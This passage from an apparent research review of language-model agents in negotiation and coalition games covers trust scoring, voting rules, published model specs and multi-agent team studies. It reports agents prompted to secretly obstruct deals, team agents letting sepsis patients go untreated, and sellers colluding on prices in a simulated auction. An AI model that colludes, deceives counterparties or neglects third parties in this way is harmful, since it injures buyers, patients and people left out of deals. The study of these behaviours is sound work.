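Guo and colleagues argue that stability depends more on consistent preferences than on correct ones. An agent that always prefers the worse of two groups will join it and stay there, while one that changes its mind whenever somebody asks will keep moving and may unsettle the other agents. In one episode with the plain prompt, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same group.

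They turn this idea into a minimum rate of stability. By their estimate, a game involves about 15 comparisons between groups, of which five are close. With the guided procedure, agents give the same answer again 86 per cent of the time in close comparisons and 98 per cent of the time in the others. If the answers are independent, the chance that all 15 are consistent is

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.38.

The outcome was stable in about 90 per cent of the episodes with consistent answers, so the predicted minimum is 0.38 × 0.90, or about 35 per cent. The observed 73.2 per cent is well above that, but a minimum this low is easy to exceed. The 90 per cent figure also comes from the experiment itself. Replacing it with the theorem's lower limit would reduce the minimum to 14 per cent.

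In the table, stability rises with consistency, which fits the argument, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of consistency from that of correctness. Agents that gave more consistent answers also gave more correct ones, and the two measures have a correlation above 0.99. The stability test also consists of asking agents for their preferences again, so an agent that changes its answers is likely to fail in any group.

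A result in the paper's appendix suggests that stable outcomes depend on more than consistency. When the researchers made the models' answers more random, agents using the guided procedure became as inconsistent as those with the plain prompt, at 64 per cent. Their outcomes were still stable 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 41.8 per cent for the plain prompt. The agents' reasons for their choices, or the quality of those choices, probably mattered too.

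The paper also proves that a stable outcome exists under certain conditions. Some such conditions are necessary, because in another of its examples no outcome is stable. A strong agent gets 0.85 alone, a weak one gets 0.25 alone, and each gets 0.32 if they work together. The weak agent always wants to join the strong one, which always wants to leave, as with Ana and Ben in the earlier example.

The theorem rules out such chases by assuming that every move that benefits the agent also raises the combined worth of all groups. This total cannot rise forever, so the moves must stop. Agents also have to recognise which moves benefit them. Guo and colleagues calculate that two groups of different value to an agent differ by at least 0.08, and the proof requires the agent's error to be less than half of that, or 0.04. The measured error was 0.14 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama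 3. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are too large for the theorem to apply. The allowed error may be even smaller than 0.04, because the printed scores imply some differences as small as 0.003.

These agents state preferences but do not bargain. Because every group shares equally, an agent with a rare skill cannot demand more, and an agent that nobody wants cannot offer to take less. In the three-person majority game, Cleo gets back into the coalition by making Ana a better offer, but here she could only state a preference for Ana's group. Two agents also cannot agree to leave together, or make promises that they could later break. The experiment tests whether models have settled preferences about teams, which is only one part of forming a coalition.

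### A party that secretly wants no deal

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) adapted the six-party bargaining exercise described earlier to study memory. In their version, five parties meet 20 times to negotiate over different projects, and the agents cast their own votes instead of having the software do it.

In one game, SkyDrop Logistics wants permits for delivery hubs on Chicago's streets. It negotiates with the city's transport department, a neighbourhood coalition, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety board. They must settle five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. The parties take turns proposing a deal for up to 15 rounds. The first deal to get four of the five votes takes effect, and the proposer counts as a yes. If no deal passes, every party receives its fallback.

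The aviation board wants the talks to fail and is prompted to hide this. The other four parties can pass a deal without it, and every game has seven to ten deals that meet all four parties' minimums. But one or two of these four are hard bargainers, who are prompted to reject a deal that only just beats their fallback unless they have good evidence that the others will give no more. The rest are pragmatists who would rather settle.

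Agents carry over only a private trust score for each other party from one game to the next, and do not see the earlier conversations. The score starts at 0.5 and ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers compared three ways of updating it. An agent could judge freely, apply a rubric of five measures such as how often a party's vote blocked a deal, or use the beta reputation system, an older method from research on online reputation.

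In the beta system, the agent only counts events. Accepting an offer that meets one's own stated conditions is a positive event. Demanding an option and then rejecting it when somebody offers it is a negative one, while merely being firm does not count. The software converts the counts into shares, adds them to the earlier evidence after reducing that by a tenth, and calculates

trust = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

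where r is the positive evidence so far and s the negative. Suppose an agent records these events:

| Party and game | Positive events | Negative events | r | s | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation board, first game | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Aviation board, second game | 0 | 2 | 0.225 | 1.675 | 0.31 |
| Couriers' guild, first game | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Couriers' guild, second game | 3 | 1 | 1.65 | 0.25 | 0.68 |

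A game with two recorded events counts as much as a game with twenty. If every event is negative, trust falls from 0.50 to 0.33 after one game and to 0.26 after two. It never falls below 1/12 (about 0.08), because older evidence loses weight.

The main results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both set to reason before answering. The same model usually played all five parties. In the version with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the aviation board their lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments by the fifth game. An agent that ranked the other four parties at random would do so 25 per cent of the time.

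The most accurate method depended on the model. Over all 20 games, Gemini identified the obstructor about 98 per cent of the time when it judged freely and about 75 per cent with the rubric, while Grok did better with the rubric. The beta system was the most dependable, with an accuracy of 89.5 to 95.4 per cent. Some errors hurt honest parties. When Gemini used the rubric and voted on a proposal from a party it distrusted, that party was usually an honest hard bargainer.

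An agent's role also affected whom it trusted. In one set of games where Grok judged freely, the pragmatists gave the obstructor an average score of 0.31, while the hard bargainers gave it 0.56. Their notes suggest that this was because hard bargainers often saw steady refusal as a sign of reliability, whereas pragmatists saw it as unwillingness to cooperate.

### Knowing the obstructor and voting accordingly

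In some games the agents saw only their trust scores and a definition, while in others they also received advice on how to use the scores. The table shows how often the games ended in a deal, with the range across the three scoring methods.

| Model and honest parties | No scores | Scores only | Scores and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0 to 46.5% | 50.5 to 53.5% |
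| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5 to 45.0% | 58.0 to 68.5% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0 to 53.0% | 45.0 to 50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0 to 48.5% | 42.5 to 52.5% |

Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points when agents received advice as well as scores. When they had only the scores, it fell in the games with one hard bargainer, slightly in some and substantially in others. Advice made little difference to Gemini, whose agreement rate with one hard bargainer rose by 6.5 to 12 points with scores alone and by 6 to 16 points with both scores and advice. None of the gains from scores alone is statistically significant for either model. Sarker and colleagues conclude that trust raises agreement only when agents receive explicit guidance, but that describes Grok better than Gemini.

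To test whether the advice worked by itself, the researchers also gave it to agents with meaningless scores. In the games with one hard bargainer, Grok reached a deal 49.0 per cent of the time when every score was 0.5 and 55.5 per cent of the time when the scores were random. Some of the 23-point gain may therefore come from the advice alone, although the ten-point gain with random scores could be chance. Grok's deal rate was 13 points higher with free judgement and real scores than with random scores, a significant difference.

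The advice raised Grok's agreement rate even when Grok received scores that agents had formed without it, so the gain did not come from more accurate scores. With one hard bargainer, the rate was 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than with the same scores alone. With two, it was 3.5 to 8 points higher, which could be chance.

In most failed games, an honest party proposed a deal that met the minimum of all four honest parties, but it fell one vote short because one hard bargainer rejected it along with the obstructor. In the version with two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and in up to 48 per cent of Grok's. The hard bargainer usually identified the obstructor, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of these cases that the obstructor's refusal made its own vote decisive.

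Some agents drew the opposite conclusion and rejected a deal because they thought it would fail anyway. In one game, an agent expected both the transport department and the aviation board to vote no, so it voted no too. The transport department voted yes, but the deal failed.

These refusals sacrificed substantial gains. In Grok's games with two hard bargainers and no trust scores, an agreement gave the average honest party about 19 points more than its fallback. But the hard bargainers were also following their instruction to hold out. The advice partly relaxed that instruction by suggesting that a bearable deal backed by trusted parties was probably close to the best available, and that waiting for a persistent blocker could be worse than settling. Grok's improvement may therefore reflect a clearer instruction about when to stop holding out as well as a better use of trust.

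Trust scores also led agents to make more proposals designed to pass without the obstructor's vote. These made up at most 13 per cent of the proposals that the researchers classified when agents had no scores, 19 to 37 per cent with scores, and 41 to 52 per cent with advice. The agents were learning to form a winning coalition of four against the fifth, though they often failed to keep it together in the vote.

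A study of two-party bargaining found a similar gap between knowledge and action in agents that were not told to hold out. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, including price, delivery date and warranty. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had any information. The seller's reasoning showed that it understood what the buyer wanted, but it tended to concede these things without asking for enough in return, unlike the hard bargainers, which conceded too little. Requiring the agents to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient, so better instructions do not always close the gap.

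### Deals worse than no deal

Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini and Grok because other models left little room for improvement or accepted deals they should have refused. The next table covers the games with two hard bargainers and no trust scores. An agreement is invalid if a party accepted less than its fallback.

| Model | Games with a deal | Invalid share of deals | Games with a valid deal |
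|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% | 81.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% | 41.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% | 47.0% |

The paper does not state whether the invalid share is a percentage of all games or only of those with a deal, but it must be the latter. Each model played 200 games, and 67.8 per cent of 200 is not a whole number. GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning made 199 deals, and 135 of those is 67.8 per cent. The last column relies on this reading.

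GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached the most deals in the table but the fewest valid ones. Grok also looks better without reasoning only if invalid deals are counted. The hard-bargainer prompt often led to deadlock between copies of Gemini or Grok, but DeepSeek V4 Flash reached a valid deal in 94 per cent of games with the same prompt, so the deadlock is not a general weakness of language models.

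In the earlier six-party example, the Green Alliance could finish below its fallback because the others could outvote it, but here parties agreed to deals that were worth less to them than their fallbacks. They may have been too agreeable, and the pragmatists' prompt may have encouraged this by telling them to give up some of their own points to get a deal through. They may also have made arithmetic mistakes, since a party has to add up five scores and compare the total with its fallback.

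The results fit poor arithmetic better than a tendency to please. Reasoning reduced GPT-5.4 Mini's invalid share from 67.8 to 14.7 per cent, as more careful calculation would. Without reasoning, its hard bargainers also rejected 58 per cent of the proposals that beat their fallback, which a model that simply tended to agree would not do. However, the table does not show whether hard bargainers or pragmatists accepted the losing deals, and reasoning might also reduce a tendency to please. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the harness display each deal's total beside the party's fallback, because poor arithmetic could not then explain why a model accepted a losing deal.

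Every game in this study contained a valid deal, so walking away was never the right result for the group. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes price negotiations in which the buyer's limit is below the seller's, and counts any agreement there as a failure. It separately records how often a model breaks its own limit. The strongest of the 13 models tested nearly always closed a deal when one was possible, but differed in how much they gained and how well they followed the rules. Each negotiation has only two parties, though, so when a model refuses a bad price, there are no others who can make a deal without it.

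## Majority rule, vetoes and the party left out

The voting rule determines whether two parties can make a deal without the third. Among studies of language models, Ali's four experiments of November 2026 come closest to the voting games of economics. In each, a single model played all three representatives, and the proposer chose a plan from a fixed list.

### An offer that could not pass

The game with fallbacks of 41, 42 and 42 points, described earlier, shows how a deal can fail even when everyone has something to gain. The proposer had four plans to choose from and needed all three votes.

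| Plan | Proposer | Requesting party | Third party | Parties that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| Offered plan | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |

The requesting party vetoed the offered plan, but the proposer could have been gambling deliberately. If p is the chance that the requesting party accepts a loss, the offer gives the proposer an expected 77p + 41(1 − p) points. This is more than the 57 points from the other compromise only if p is above 16/36, or about 44 per cent. Across the two experiments of this type, the party that stood to lose voted no all 165 times.

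One party had asked for a plan good for all three, but Ali points out that the voting record alone would show only that this party blocked a deal. The rubric in Sarker and colleagues' experiment counted blocked deals, so the party would have received a lower score.

### GPT-4.1 under two voting rules

Ali compared majority rule with unanimity by having GPT-4.1 play 18 games with eight plans each. In 12 of the games, the three parties' interests conflicted, and only one plan was better for everyone than the fallback. In the other six, the same plan was best for all three parties.

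The proposer made an opening offer, and the other two parties made simultaneous counteroffers. The proposer then made a final offer, and all three voted. Ali ran this last stage twice for each game and rule, once showing the proposer only which plans the others had named and once also showing it their messages. The 12 conflict games therefore produced 24 final offers under each rule.

| Result in the conflict games | Majority rule | Unanimity |
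|---|---|---|
| Deal that made one party worse off | 15 | 0 |
| Deal that made everyone better off | 0 | 2 |
| No change | 9 | 22 |

Under majority rule, all 15 deals left one party with less than its fallback. Ali calculated that every deal would have failed if the same ballots had needed to be unanimous, so someone voted against each one, but the two parties that gained could outvote the third. After reading the other parties' messages, the proposer conceded an estimated 4.4 points less, with an interval from 12.4 points less to 1.3 points more.

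GPT-4.1 had instructions to maximise its own payoff, so these deals are weak evidence of greed. Only one plan in eight helped everybody, so most ways to gain also hurt somebody.

The veto protected the party that did worst, which received on average 5.1 points more under unanimity than under majority rule, on a scale from 0 to 100, across all 18 games. Both rules led to the same plan in the six games without a conflict, so the difference came entirely from the other 12, where it averaged about 7.7 points. But the party usually gained only by avoiding a loss, since 22 of the 24 final offers changed nothing.

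All three parties largely overlooked the compromise. Under unanimity, proposers put it to a final vote in two of 24 attempts, and the other parties named it in none of their 24 counteroffers. Random choice among the eight plans would have picked it about three times in 24.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described this trade-off in 1962. Miller and Vanberg explain in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* that Buchanan and Tullock argued a stricter voting rule protects people from harmful decisions but makes agreement harder, because anyone with a veto can hold out for more. GPT-4.1's results fit the trade-off but not this explanation. Only two plans that were good for everyone reached a final vote, and both passed, so no voter blocked such a plan. The deals failed because the proposers hardly ever offered a plan that was good for everyone.

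Some of the missed gains also result from the fixed list of plans. In the game with fallbacks of 41, 42 and 42, the failed offer was worth 181 points in total, more than any other plan and 56 more than the fallback. If the parties could have transferred points, the proposer could have given the requesting party ten of its 77. The result would have been 67, 43 and 71, which is better than the fallback for everyone and better for the proposer than either compromise. Miller and Vanberg make the same point about real projects, where those who gain can in principle compensate those who lose.

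### Showing the proposer who gains

If proposers fail because they don't work out who would gain, telling them should help. Ali returned to GPT-4.1's games and collected new final offers, without holding a vote. Some proposers received an aid with the number of parties that would gain from each plan, a reminder of how many votes a plan needed, and an instruction to assume that the others would vote for a gain and against a loss. In the 12 conflict games under unanimity, proposers chose the compromise once with the standard instructions and nine times with the aid.

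With the aid, proposers could see how the others would vote, so they did not have to predict it. Ali therefore tested the count more narrowly with Qwen3-Next-80B. Each game had four plans, structured like those in the first table, and required unanimity. The proposer's favourite plan hurt one party, and that party could publicly ask for a different plan. Two copies of the proposer then saw the same payoffs and the same request, but only one saw how many parties each plan would benefit. Each copy made one offer, and fresh copies of the model voted on it.

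In an initial run of 60 games, the copy with the counts also received a reminder that it needed three votes. Agreements that benefited everyone rose from one to 37. To separate the effect of the counts from that of the reminder, Ali ran 60 new games in which both copies received the reminder. In these games, agreements that benefited everyone rose from six to 31, an increase of 41.7 percentage points with a 95 per cent interval from 18.8 to 58.5. Ali warns against subtracting one increase from the other to measure the effect of the reminder, because the two runs used different games.

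The published totals show which plans the proposers offered in the second run.

| Plan offered | Without counts | With counts |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer's favourite, which hurts the requesting party | 54 | 29 |
| Compromise that pays the proposer more | 2 | 14 |
| Compromise that the other party requested | 4 | 17 |
| Fallback | 0 | 0 |

In all 60 games, the party facing a loss asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. Without the counts, Qwen granted the request in only four games and chose the other compromise in two. In the remaining 54, it offered the plan with the highest payoff for itself, and the requesting party vetoed it. An overly agreeable proposer would have granted the request, while a skilled selfish one would have chosen the other compromise every time, since it was the best plan for the proposer that could pass.

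Qwen had the knowledge it needed to avoid this. In a qualifying test, it identified its own best plan in 11 of 12 cases and voted correctly in all 12 cases where its vote was decisive. It could vote sensibly when it faced a loss itself, but as a proposer it apparently did not use what it knew about voting to predict the vote. It may have taken the instruction to maximise its payoff to mean choosing the largest number in its own column.

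Deliberate gambling is a less likely explanation for most of these offers. The proposer could already see everyone's payoffs, so the counts gave it no new information and should not have changed its offer if it had already weighed the risk. But in 26 of the 60 games, only the copy with the counts reached an agreement. The 29 proposers that saw the counts and still offered their favourite plan may have been gambling, or they may have ignored the counts.

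### How far the counts helped

Two of the four plans were good for everyone, so a proposer that picked at random would offer one of them half the time. The counts corrected a bias in Qwen's proposals, but with them it still offered one of these plans in only 31 of 60 games, hardly better than chance. Ali also notes that always offering the requested plan would have put one of them to the vote in all 60 games.

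In the games without counts, Qwen offered a mutually beneficial plan only six times and never offered the fallback. If it had simply been confused and chosen at random, it would have offered a mutually beneficial plan in about 30 games and the fallback in some others. It consistently offered the one plan that was sure to fail if the others followed their instructions.

The proposer may also have followed a simple rule with the counts, such as choosing any plan marked with a three. The offers fit this explanation. A proposer that used the counts to rule out hopeless plans and then maximised its own payoff would have chosen the compromise that gave it the higher payoff all 31 times. Qwen chose it 14 times and the requested plan 17 times, close to an even split. Some of the 17 could be concessions to the other party, but then it is odd that Qwen made so few concessions without the counts.

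Qwen played every role, but that does not excuse the proposer's mistake, because copies of itself should have been easy to predict. It does mean the experiment doesn't show how Qwen would treat people or other models. GPT-4.1 made similar offers in the earlier games under unanimity, so the problem is not limited to one company's model. However, the effect of the counts on actual agreements has been measured only with Qwen.

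Ali designed each experiment after seeing the results of the previous one and did not apply a statistical correction across the series. This matters little for the final comparison, because Ali specified it in advance and its p-value is about 4 in 10 million.

A more important limitation is that GPT-4.1 and this version of Qwen do not reason at length before answering, while the strongest models of December 2026 do. In the five-party negotiations, reasoning sharply reduced the share of bad deals that GPT-5.4 Mini accepted, and it might also help proposers. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games with over 30 models and found that more capable models increased the total gains but also took more from weaker opponents. If this holds in Ali's games, a stronger proposer would stop making offers that cannot pass and choose the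 compromise that favours itself.

### Voters who could see what they would lose

Qwen voted so well that its results may not be typical. Over the two runs, all 75 plans that were good for everyone passed, and no party accepted a loss. However, each voter saw its payoff from the offer next to its fallback. Ali had also chosen Qwen partly for its voting. The qualifying test required a model to make at least 23 of 24 decisions correctly and to reject every decisive offer that would leave the voter worse off. A smaller candidate model got 22 right and was excluded.

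Other models respond to their fallbacks much less reliably. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models as responders in an ultimatum game and varied their fallback, the payoff for refusing an offer. Only one model adjusted its minimum acceptable offer to match its fallback. Another accepted every offer, and in all 540 games it took 10 points when refusing would have guaranteed it 40. Two models refused nearly every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earns more than refusing.

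A proposer's success therefore depends on who is voting. If the model that accepts everything had been the requesting party in Ali's first table, the offer of 77, 33 and 71 would have passed, and the proposer would have looked like a shrewd bargainer even though it had reasoned no more about the vote.

The single vote also makes a veto less useful than in a longer negotiation. In Sarker and colleagues' games, the prompt told any party that rejected a deal to say publicly what would have to change, and the next proposer could respond. Qwen's proposers had no second chance, so the experiments may overstate how many deals would be lost if talks could continue. But the requesting party had already told the proposers what it wanted, and without the counts they offered it something else in 56 of 60 games.

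GPT-4o behaved very differently from these proposers in Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game, giving most of the gain to whoever accepted its offer. Excessive agreeableness could explain GPT-4o's offers but not Qwen's. Both models might have failed to work out the least that the other side would accept. In the chip game, the other players' values were hidden, and GPT-4o offered too much. In Ali's games, Qwen could see everyone's payoffs, so it could easily find its own best plan, but it offered the other party too little. This explanation is speculative because the two studies used different models and different games.

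### People with a veto, and a missing experiment

In the Baron-Ferejohn model, a proposer who needs both of the other votes has to offer both voters a share. People do this without practice. When Miller and Vanberg compared unanimity with majority rule in an experiment with 48 Oxford students, 99 per cent of proposers under unanimity asked for between 31 and 40 per cent of the money. Under majority rule, fewer than a quarter asked for so little. Even so, only 70 per cent of first-round proposals passed under unanimity, compared with 87 per cent under majority rule, partly because voters with a veto were more likely to refuse low offers. Qwen, by contrast, lost agreements because it made proposals that a sensible voter had to refuse.

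People also leave somebody out under majority rule. In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining* (Tremewan and Vanberg, 2018), 105 people could make and accept proposals at any time, and 72 per cent of the agreements under majority rule gave one player nothing. In the first game the figure was 37 per cent, which is the fairer comparison for a model without experience. GPT-4.1's deals hurt one party in 63 per cent of its conflict games, but the two rates measure different things, because people could always choose an equal split.

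Unlike Ali's representatives, people who were about to be left out could also break up a pair by offering one of its members more than half. Perhaps for this reason, the person who proposed the final division received less than a partner did in 23 per cent of the games under majority rule. GPT-4.1's representatives could make a counteroffer, but only the proposer decided what to put to the vote.

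No published study appears to have run the standard Baron-Ferejohn game on language models, as of early December 2026. The pirate game described earlier is the most similar, but a Baron-Ferejohn proposer who loses the vote, unlike a pirate, stays in the game as a voter whom the others may need. An earlier version of the pirate game study, *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), scored 13 models on how well they proposed and voted. Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 88 points out of 100. Larger models did not always do better. The smallest version of Llama 3.1 scored 78 and the largest 66, though the largest model's scores varied widely between runs.

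The standard game would help separate explanations that Ali's design cannot. A skilled selfish proposer would change its offer with the voting rule, while one that ignores the veto would offer much the same under both rules. The game would also test voters harder. In Ali's games, accepting any gain is correct, so an overly agreeable voter and a selfish one both accept. In a Baron-Ferejohn game with 100 points that shrink by a tenth after each refusal, a selfish voter should refuse an offer of 15, because another round is worth 30 to it on average. Later rounds would show whether a proposer makes a better offer after a veto. The experiment would not need to be large, since Ali's four studies together used only 1,644 model requests.

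## What alignment training covers when there are several parties

The representatives in Ali's voting games were following their prompts when they outvoted a third party. A company that lets an agent bargain for real clients has to decide whether it wants its agent to do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave, which they use in training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

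OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, so the new edition organises its guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a model should be faithful to human intent, minimise harm, be honest and transparent, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected.

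A deal between Ana's agent and Ben also affects Cleo, who isn't in the conversation. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach, and values alone don't determine how much of Ana's money the agent should give up for Cleo's sake.

An earlier edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) set out a chain of command for conflicting instructions. The Spec's own root rules come first, followed by messages from OpenAI, the developer and the user. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this order essentially unchanged. So if Ben writes "accept 10 dollars" and the harness passes his message on as a tool output, Ana's agent should treat it as information, not an order.

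The case is less clear if the harness puts every player's messages into the user slot, which Yang and colleagues say software often does. An unquoted message there has a user's authority, and a later instruction replaces a conflicting earlier one. Taken literally, these rules would let Ben overrule Ana by speaking last. A capable model would probably work out that Ben is not its client, but the harness can remove the doubt by quoting his messages.

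Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic relies more on character and judgement than on rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) asks Claude to help its clients and society while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. It compares Claude to a contractor who follows the clients' plans but respects the safety codes that protect everyone else. It also holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what it is asked to do. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* collects passages from the document, including one about being courteous to AI agents that Claude does not take instructions from.

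The table lists the guidance that comes closest to four questions a bargaining agent faces.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty towards a counterparty | Be truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of | Avoid deceptive actions |
| Interests of people the model does not represent | Consider foreseeable consequences and those affected | Serve clients without breaking protections for others |
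| Promises to other agents | Follow social and professional norms | Avoid deceptive actions, and be courteous |
| Combining with other agents | Obey the law, and do not get round a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly | Weigh harm to third parties, especially if nobody asked for the action |

Most of this guidance is general, so an agent has to work out how it applies in a coalition. Under a new rule that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. In an experiment, a model that follows this rule should take into account how a price-fixing scheme affects buyers, even if the buyers appear to be simulated.

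### Training data and tests

A written rule changes behaviour only if training teaches the model to apply it. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. It also said it had fine-tuned its models on conversations in which the model plays only one participant, called the assistant. The new edition of the Spec calls the model "GPT" instead. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) attributes this change to the model's broader range of uses.

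A model playing one participant isn't a problem in itself, since a human negotiator does the same. It matters more whether the other participants want different things, and whether the people or models judging the replies consider what those participants lose. AI companies publish too little about their training data for outsiders to tell how often either is the case.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of evaluations that OpenAI uses to test whether its models follow the Spec. The Spec's topics include conflicting instructions, risky situations and honesty, all of which matter in bargaining. But a model could pass a test of honesty towards its user and still mislead the user's counterparty.

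Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) say in *GT-HARMBENCH* that most safety tests examine one model at a time. They used GPT-5.1 to turn entries in a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 two-player games, which they gave to 15 models. In one game, a defence minister and a rival state each choose whether to limit autonomous weapons or race ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to race ahead.

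An answer counted as right if it led to the largest total payoff for the two players. The models were right 61 per cent of the time on average, with scores from 33 per cent for Qwen3 30B to 87 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models were not consistently better. For example, Llama 3.3 70B scored 81 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 63 per cent. Changes to the games, such as adding a mediator, improved the results by up to 31 per cent.

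This scoring method leaves out everyone who isn't a player. Suppose two sellers face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and cooperating means keeping prices high. Their combined payoff is largest when both cooperate, so by this standard price-fixing would be the right answer, however much it cost the buyers.

### From one agent to a team

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model makes the same ethical choices in a team as it does alone. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost 4,000 dollars, discharging one cost 500, and every patient with untreated sepsis would die. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than 1,000 dollars per patient.

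Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, but the budget was enough to treat only 14, so no program could save every patient and stay within budget. The agents had to decide how far to sacrifice lives to save money.

Srinivasan and colleagues had either a single agent write the program or a manager divide the work among eight programmers, who could not talk to one another. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of the sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview (the most capable of the five), 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

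The second task was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, where the articles with the most views were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. (Nobody could meet the target of at most 5 per cent misinformation, because half of the 90 articles were misinformation and any list of 50 had to include at least five of them. This doesn't affect the comparison, since single agents faced the same problem.)

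Srinivasan and colleagues also gave the models ten consulting assignments, which ranged from managing a car plant's waste to getting round sanctions. Another Claude model judged proposals from teams of Opus 4.1 to be clearly less ethical than those from a single agent. The gaps for the other models were smaller. Across the three kinds of task, the gap showed no clear trend as models became more capable. A developer can't predict the gap from tests of a single agent, or from a team's results on a different task.

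Much of the gap in the sepsis task came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. A programmer agent assigned one module might never run the whole program, or might see it sending sick patients home and regard that as another agent's job. Srinivasan and colleagues had a model check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the full program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. They then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the plain team remained after accounting for these three behaviours.

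| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, compared with the plain team | Left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage. Most of that comes from attempts to fix the problem, since accounting for testing and noticing alone leaves 16.8 points of the advantage. The estimate is uncertain because agents that try to fix a program may also differ from others in unmeasured ways. The model that read the transcripts also had access to how each run had ended, which could have affected its judgements, although it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the same behaviours helped to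 explain the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The safety lead was one of the eight programmers, with responsibility for the whole system and the power to change any file. Appointing one worked reliably for three of the five models in the sepsis task. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Before dividing up the work, the manager wrote a safety document setting out what the whole system had to achieve. The document did not make agents test more or notice more harm, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own modules. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy in both programming tasks.

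These agents shared a goal and had no reason to exclude or betray one another, so the study doesn't test bargaining. It does show that a model with a narrow role can neglect a value it would act on if it were working alone. Negotiators also have narrow roles. If one agent represents Ana and another represents Ben, neither is responsible for looking after Cleo. An experimenter could test a similar remedy by giving a neutral chair responsibility for anyone without a representative, and the power to reopen a deal.

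### Price-fixing and political neutrality

Agents with competing goals can also act together against outsiders. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, describes a simulated auction in which language models played three buyers and three sellers for eight rounds. The prompt instructed each model to maximise its total profit and explained how to send optional messages, but did not suggest what to write.

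Sellers used the messages to agree on minimum prices and to take turns winning trades. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to the other sellers, "We must stay firm and not undercut." OpenAI's o3 scored each agent's conduct from the logs, on a scale of 0 to 10 for illegality. Grok 4 scored 7 or more in 75 per cent of games, DeepSeek R1 in 71 per cent, Claude Opus 4 in 36 per cent and Grok 3 Beta, the lowest of the 13 models, in 19 per cent.

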